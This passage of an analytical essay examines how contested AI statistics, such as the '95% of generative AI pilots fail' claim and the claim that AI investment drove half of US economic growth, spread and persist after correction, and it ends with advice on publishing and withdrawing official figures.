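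The more serious objection is that officials can apply such rules selectively. In each agency, a political appointee runs the process for judging violations and can choose whether to consult scientists. Agency heads can request waivers, and they alone decide how far the rules apply to national security work. Nobody can enforce the order in court. An administration could therefore pursue errors only in forecasts it dislikes. The Daily Climate's *Trump moves to rewrite the rules of science* reports that more than 6,000 scientists, academics and physicians signed a letter warning that the order undermines scientific independence. But Marlo Lewis of the Competitive Enterprise Institute welcomed the order as a direct response to the difficulty of reproducing published research.

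The order's wording is also stricter about pessimistic scenarios than optimistic ones. Agencies should rely on "highly unlikely and overly precautionary" scenarios only where the law requires it or the scenario is otherwise pertinent, but the order sets no matching limit on highly unlikely and overly optimistic ones. Read literally, the order would require an agency to have a special reason to base a decision on an improbable AI catastrophe but not on an improbable AI boom, although the agency would have to disclose the likelihood of both.

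### "95% of generative AI pilots fail"

Numbers can also survive a refutation when no government is involved. In August 2025, news outlets reported that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots were failing. The first source was *The GenAI Divide*, a report from NANDA, a project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that develops technology for AI agents. The podcast host Wiblin (2026) went back to the report and found that the percentages describe all the companies studied, not just those that ran pilots:

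| Stage reached with a custom AI tool | Share of companies | Number, if out of 52 |
|---|---|---|
| Investigated one | 60% | About 31 |
| Ran a pilot | 20% | About 10 |
| Put one into successful use | 5% | 2 or 3 |

The 95% counts every company that did not succeed, including the 80% that never ran a pilot. A quarter of the companies that ran one succeeded. The report's own figures therefore contradict the claim, though the report makes the same mistake by describing the result as a 95% failure rate. It also set a high bar for success. A tool had to have a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit within six months, so one that only broke even counted as a failure.

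The sample was smaller than most readers were told. Fortune (2025), which made the claim famous, described 150 interviews and a survey of 350 employees. PPC Land reports interviews with 52 organisations and a survey of 153 senior leaders at four conferences. Wiblin thinks the 5% comes from the interviews alone. If three of the 52 companies succeeded, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 16%. The corrected figure of a quarter is even less certain, because three successes in ten pilots would give an interval from 7% to 65%.

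Forbes, Axios, The Hill and Harvard Business Review all repeated the claim, according to Wiblin, and it contributed to a fall in technology shares. Reporters could not easily check it, because the link to the report led to a form for requesting a copy. By February 2026 Fortune had not corrected the sample size. The University of Rochester's *AI Use in the Workplace*, a research list for readers interested in productivity, still includes the report's summary that 95% of organisations are "getting zero return".

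Wiblin's correction needs checking too. The report found that staff at over 90% of the companies regularly used AI tools such as ChatGPT for work, but the written introduction to Wiblin's episode changes this to "over 90% of staff at all surveyed companies". Wiblin also concludes that a quarter of custom projects "rapidly turn a profit", although a productivity gain was enough to count as a success.

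The claim suited people who think AI is overhyped, but its four authors were all working on AI agents, and they recommended agent technology, including NANDA, as the remedy for failing projects. Their interest doesn't show that the numbers are wrong, but few people who heard about "the MIT study" would have known of it.

### Did AI supply half of American growth?

In November 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, cited another claim, one that suited enthusiasts. The Wall Street Journal had reported that AI-related investment accounted for half of US economic growth in the first half of the year, and Sacks warned that a reversal would risk a recession. Asianet Newsable reported the figure as nearly half of GDP rather than half of its growth. By the usual measure, such investment is only about 4% of GDP. Trump also called AI investment a "Growth Engine" that month and said state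 regulation could undermine it, Gizmodo reports.

An even higher figure was already circulating from the Harvard economist Jason Furman, who had calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92% of growth in the same six months. The Catalan newspaper Ara (2025) gave 98% in its summary and 92% in the article. According to Lichtenberg (2025), in *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half*, Furman added that without the investment boom, lower interest rates and electricity prices might have made up for about half of its contribution to growth.

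The main problem with these figures is imports. GDP measures what a country produces. Suppose an American company spends $100 million on a data centre, including $60 million on servers from abroad. Investment rises by $100 million, but statisticians subtract the $60 million of imports, so GDP rises by $40 million. Counting only the investment treats servers assembled in Mexico or Vietnam as US production.

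Bank of Italy economists Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) subtracted imports from technology investment in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*. They found that the remainder added about 0.3, 0.6 and 0.2 percentage points to annualised growth in the first three quarters of 2025. They put this at around 20% of growth, though dividing their own quarterly figures gives about 15%, or 28% for the first half alone, the period in Sacks's claim. Their second method, adding up the output of technology industries, gave about 40%, which is closer to a half than to zero but includes a lot of activity unrelated to AI.

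Staff at the Federal Reserve have since published a method that others can repeat. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, multiply each category's share of GDP by its annualised growth rate, with a small correction for compounding. A category that makes up 2% of GDP and grows at 40% a year therefore adds about 0.8 points. They include software, data centres, power facilities and computers, then subtract net imports of computers and parts. Because some imported computers go to consumers, they count only part of the trade. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) gives their results:

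| | Last quarter of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution before imports | 0.75 points | 1.18 points |
| Net imports | −0.61 points | −0.45 points |
| Contribution after imports | 0.14 points | 0.73 points |

Growth in the first quarter of 2026 was 2.1%, so AI-related investment supplied 56% of it before subtracting imports and 35% after. The share can also jump when growth is weak, and it has no sensible meaning when the economy shrinks, as it did in early 2025.

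The bank economist Knightley (2026) shows in *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?* that the estimate of AI's share depends heavily on what is counted. For the year to the second quarter of 2026, the broadest measure gives 50.2% of growth. Leaving out equipment such as medical instruments and photocopiers lowers the share to 44%, and subtracting imports lowers it to 36%. Knightley settles on about a third because some of the software and computers counted have nothing to do with AI.

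"Half of growth" is therefore supported as a figure for investment before imports are subtracted, but it is missing that qualification. Later analysis contradicts it as a measure of how much AI added to American output. Sacks's warning about a recession is harder to dismiss. If companies stopped buying servers, imports would fall too, offsetting some of the effect on output, but a fall in technology shares could make households spend less. Knightley estimates that gains in share prices since late 2022 support about $144 billion of consumer spending a year.

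Some sceptics overcorrected. Gizmodo reported Goldman Sachs's view that AI had added "basically zero" to growth in 2025. After a Washington Post article on the same subject, Marcus, in *Turns out Generative AI was a scam*, treated the discredited growth figure as a sign that AI's economic impact may be much smaller than people had been led to believe. But subtracting imports only accounts for where companies bought their equipment and doesn't show whether that equipment is useful.

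### Do corrections change later citations?

Nobody seems to have measured what happens after an error is found in an AI forecast or capability estimate. The closest evidence comes from retracted scientific papers, which researchers often keep citing without mentioning the retraction.

The growth claim fits that pattern. In September 2025, two months before Sacks's post, Fortune (2025) reported that Goldman Sachs, after adjusting for imports, had put AI's contribution at about 0.3 points of growth a year. Official statistics captured only about 0.1 points of that. In May 2026 Sacks, who had by then left the White House, raised the claim to 75% of first-quarter growth. *Trump's former AI czar says the quiet part out loud* (Bove, 2026), also published by Fortune, supported the figure by dividing 1.52 points of investment by 2% growth, without subtracting imports.

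White House economists also used an inflated figure. In January 2026 the Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* stated that AI investment had increased GDP at an annualised rate of 1.3% in the first half of 2025. The passage and its footnotes contain no calculation or adjustment for imports. The economists added that this figure seemed to rule out the lowest estimates of AI's long-run effect, which start at 0.9% of GDP after ten years. But an annualised 1.3% over six months raises GDP by only about 0.65%, and Carpinelli and colleagues' figures imply about 0.2% after imports. The long-run estimates also describe productivity gains, not spending on data centres. The passage does not meet the gold standard order's rule about stating assumptions, whether or not the order strictly covers it.

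Providing a replacement number may work better than refutation alone. After British ministers began quoting the government's own estimate of £55 to £140 billion, they mostly used that range instead of the £400 billion figure. Technology executives quoted in a government press release in January 2026 still used the older figure. This is only one case, and officials may have preferred an estimate from their own department.

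### Preventing the problem

The most useful precaution is to publish the calculation on the same day as the number. Soto and colleagues released their formula, its weaknesses and a data file together, so a critic can redo the calculation without power facilities. Critics could neither confirm nor refute the range of £55 to £140 billion until British officials published the working behind it.

The number also needs two dates, one for the period it describes and one for the estimate. When official growth for the first quarter of 2026 stood at 1.6%, Econbrowser's *AI Capex and Accounting for US GDP Growth* reported Soto and colleagues' estimate of the contribution from AI capex as 0.63 percentage points, or 39% of growth. After revisions, theelevant figures were 0.73 points out of 2.1% growth, or 35%. Both estimates were correct when published. Wording such as "About 35% of growth in the first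 quarter of 2026, net of imports, as estimated in July 2026" helps readers judge when to look for a newer figure.

A department can make one official responsible for each headline number and record that official's post as well as their name, since officials change jobs. The official would keep a list of the speeches and documents that use the number, watch for new data and warn speechwriters. This might have stopped Canada's prime minister from presenting the outdated 12% figure as current.

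If the number is wrong, the department should withdraw it openly, as South Africa's communications minister did with the draft AI policy that cited invented sources. If the department quietly edits the page instead, copies of the old figure will keep circulating with no public record that it was wrong. A correction notice should stay at the original address and give the old figure, the new one, the cause of the error and any conclusions that change. The department can then use the official's list to see whom to tell, starting with the departments that have repeated the number.
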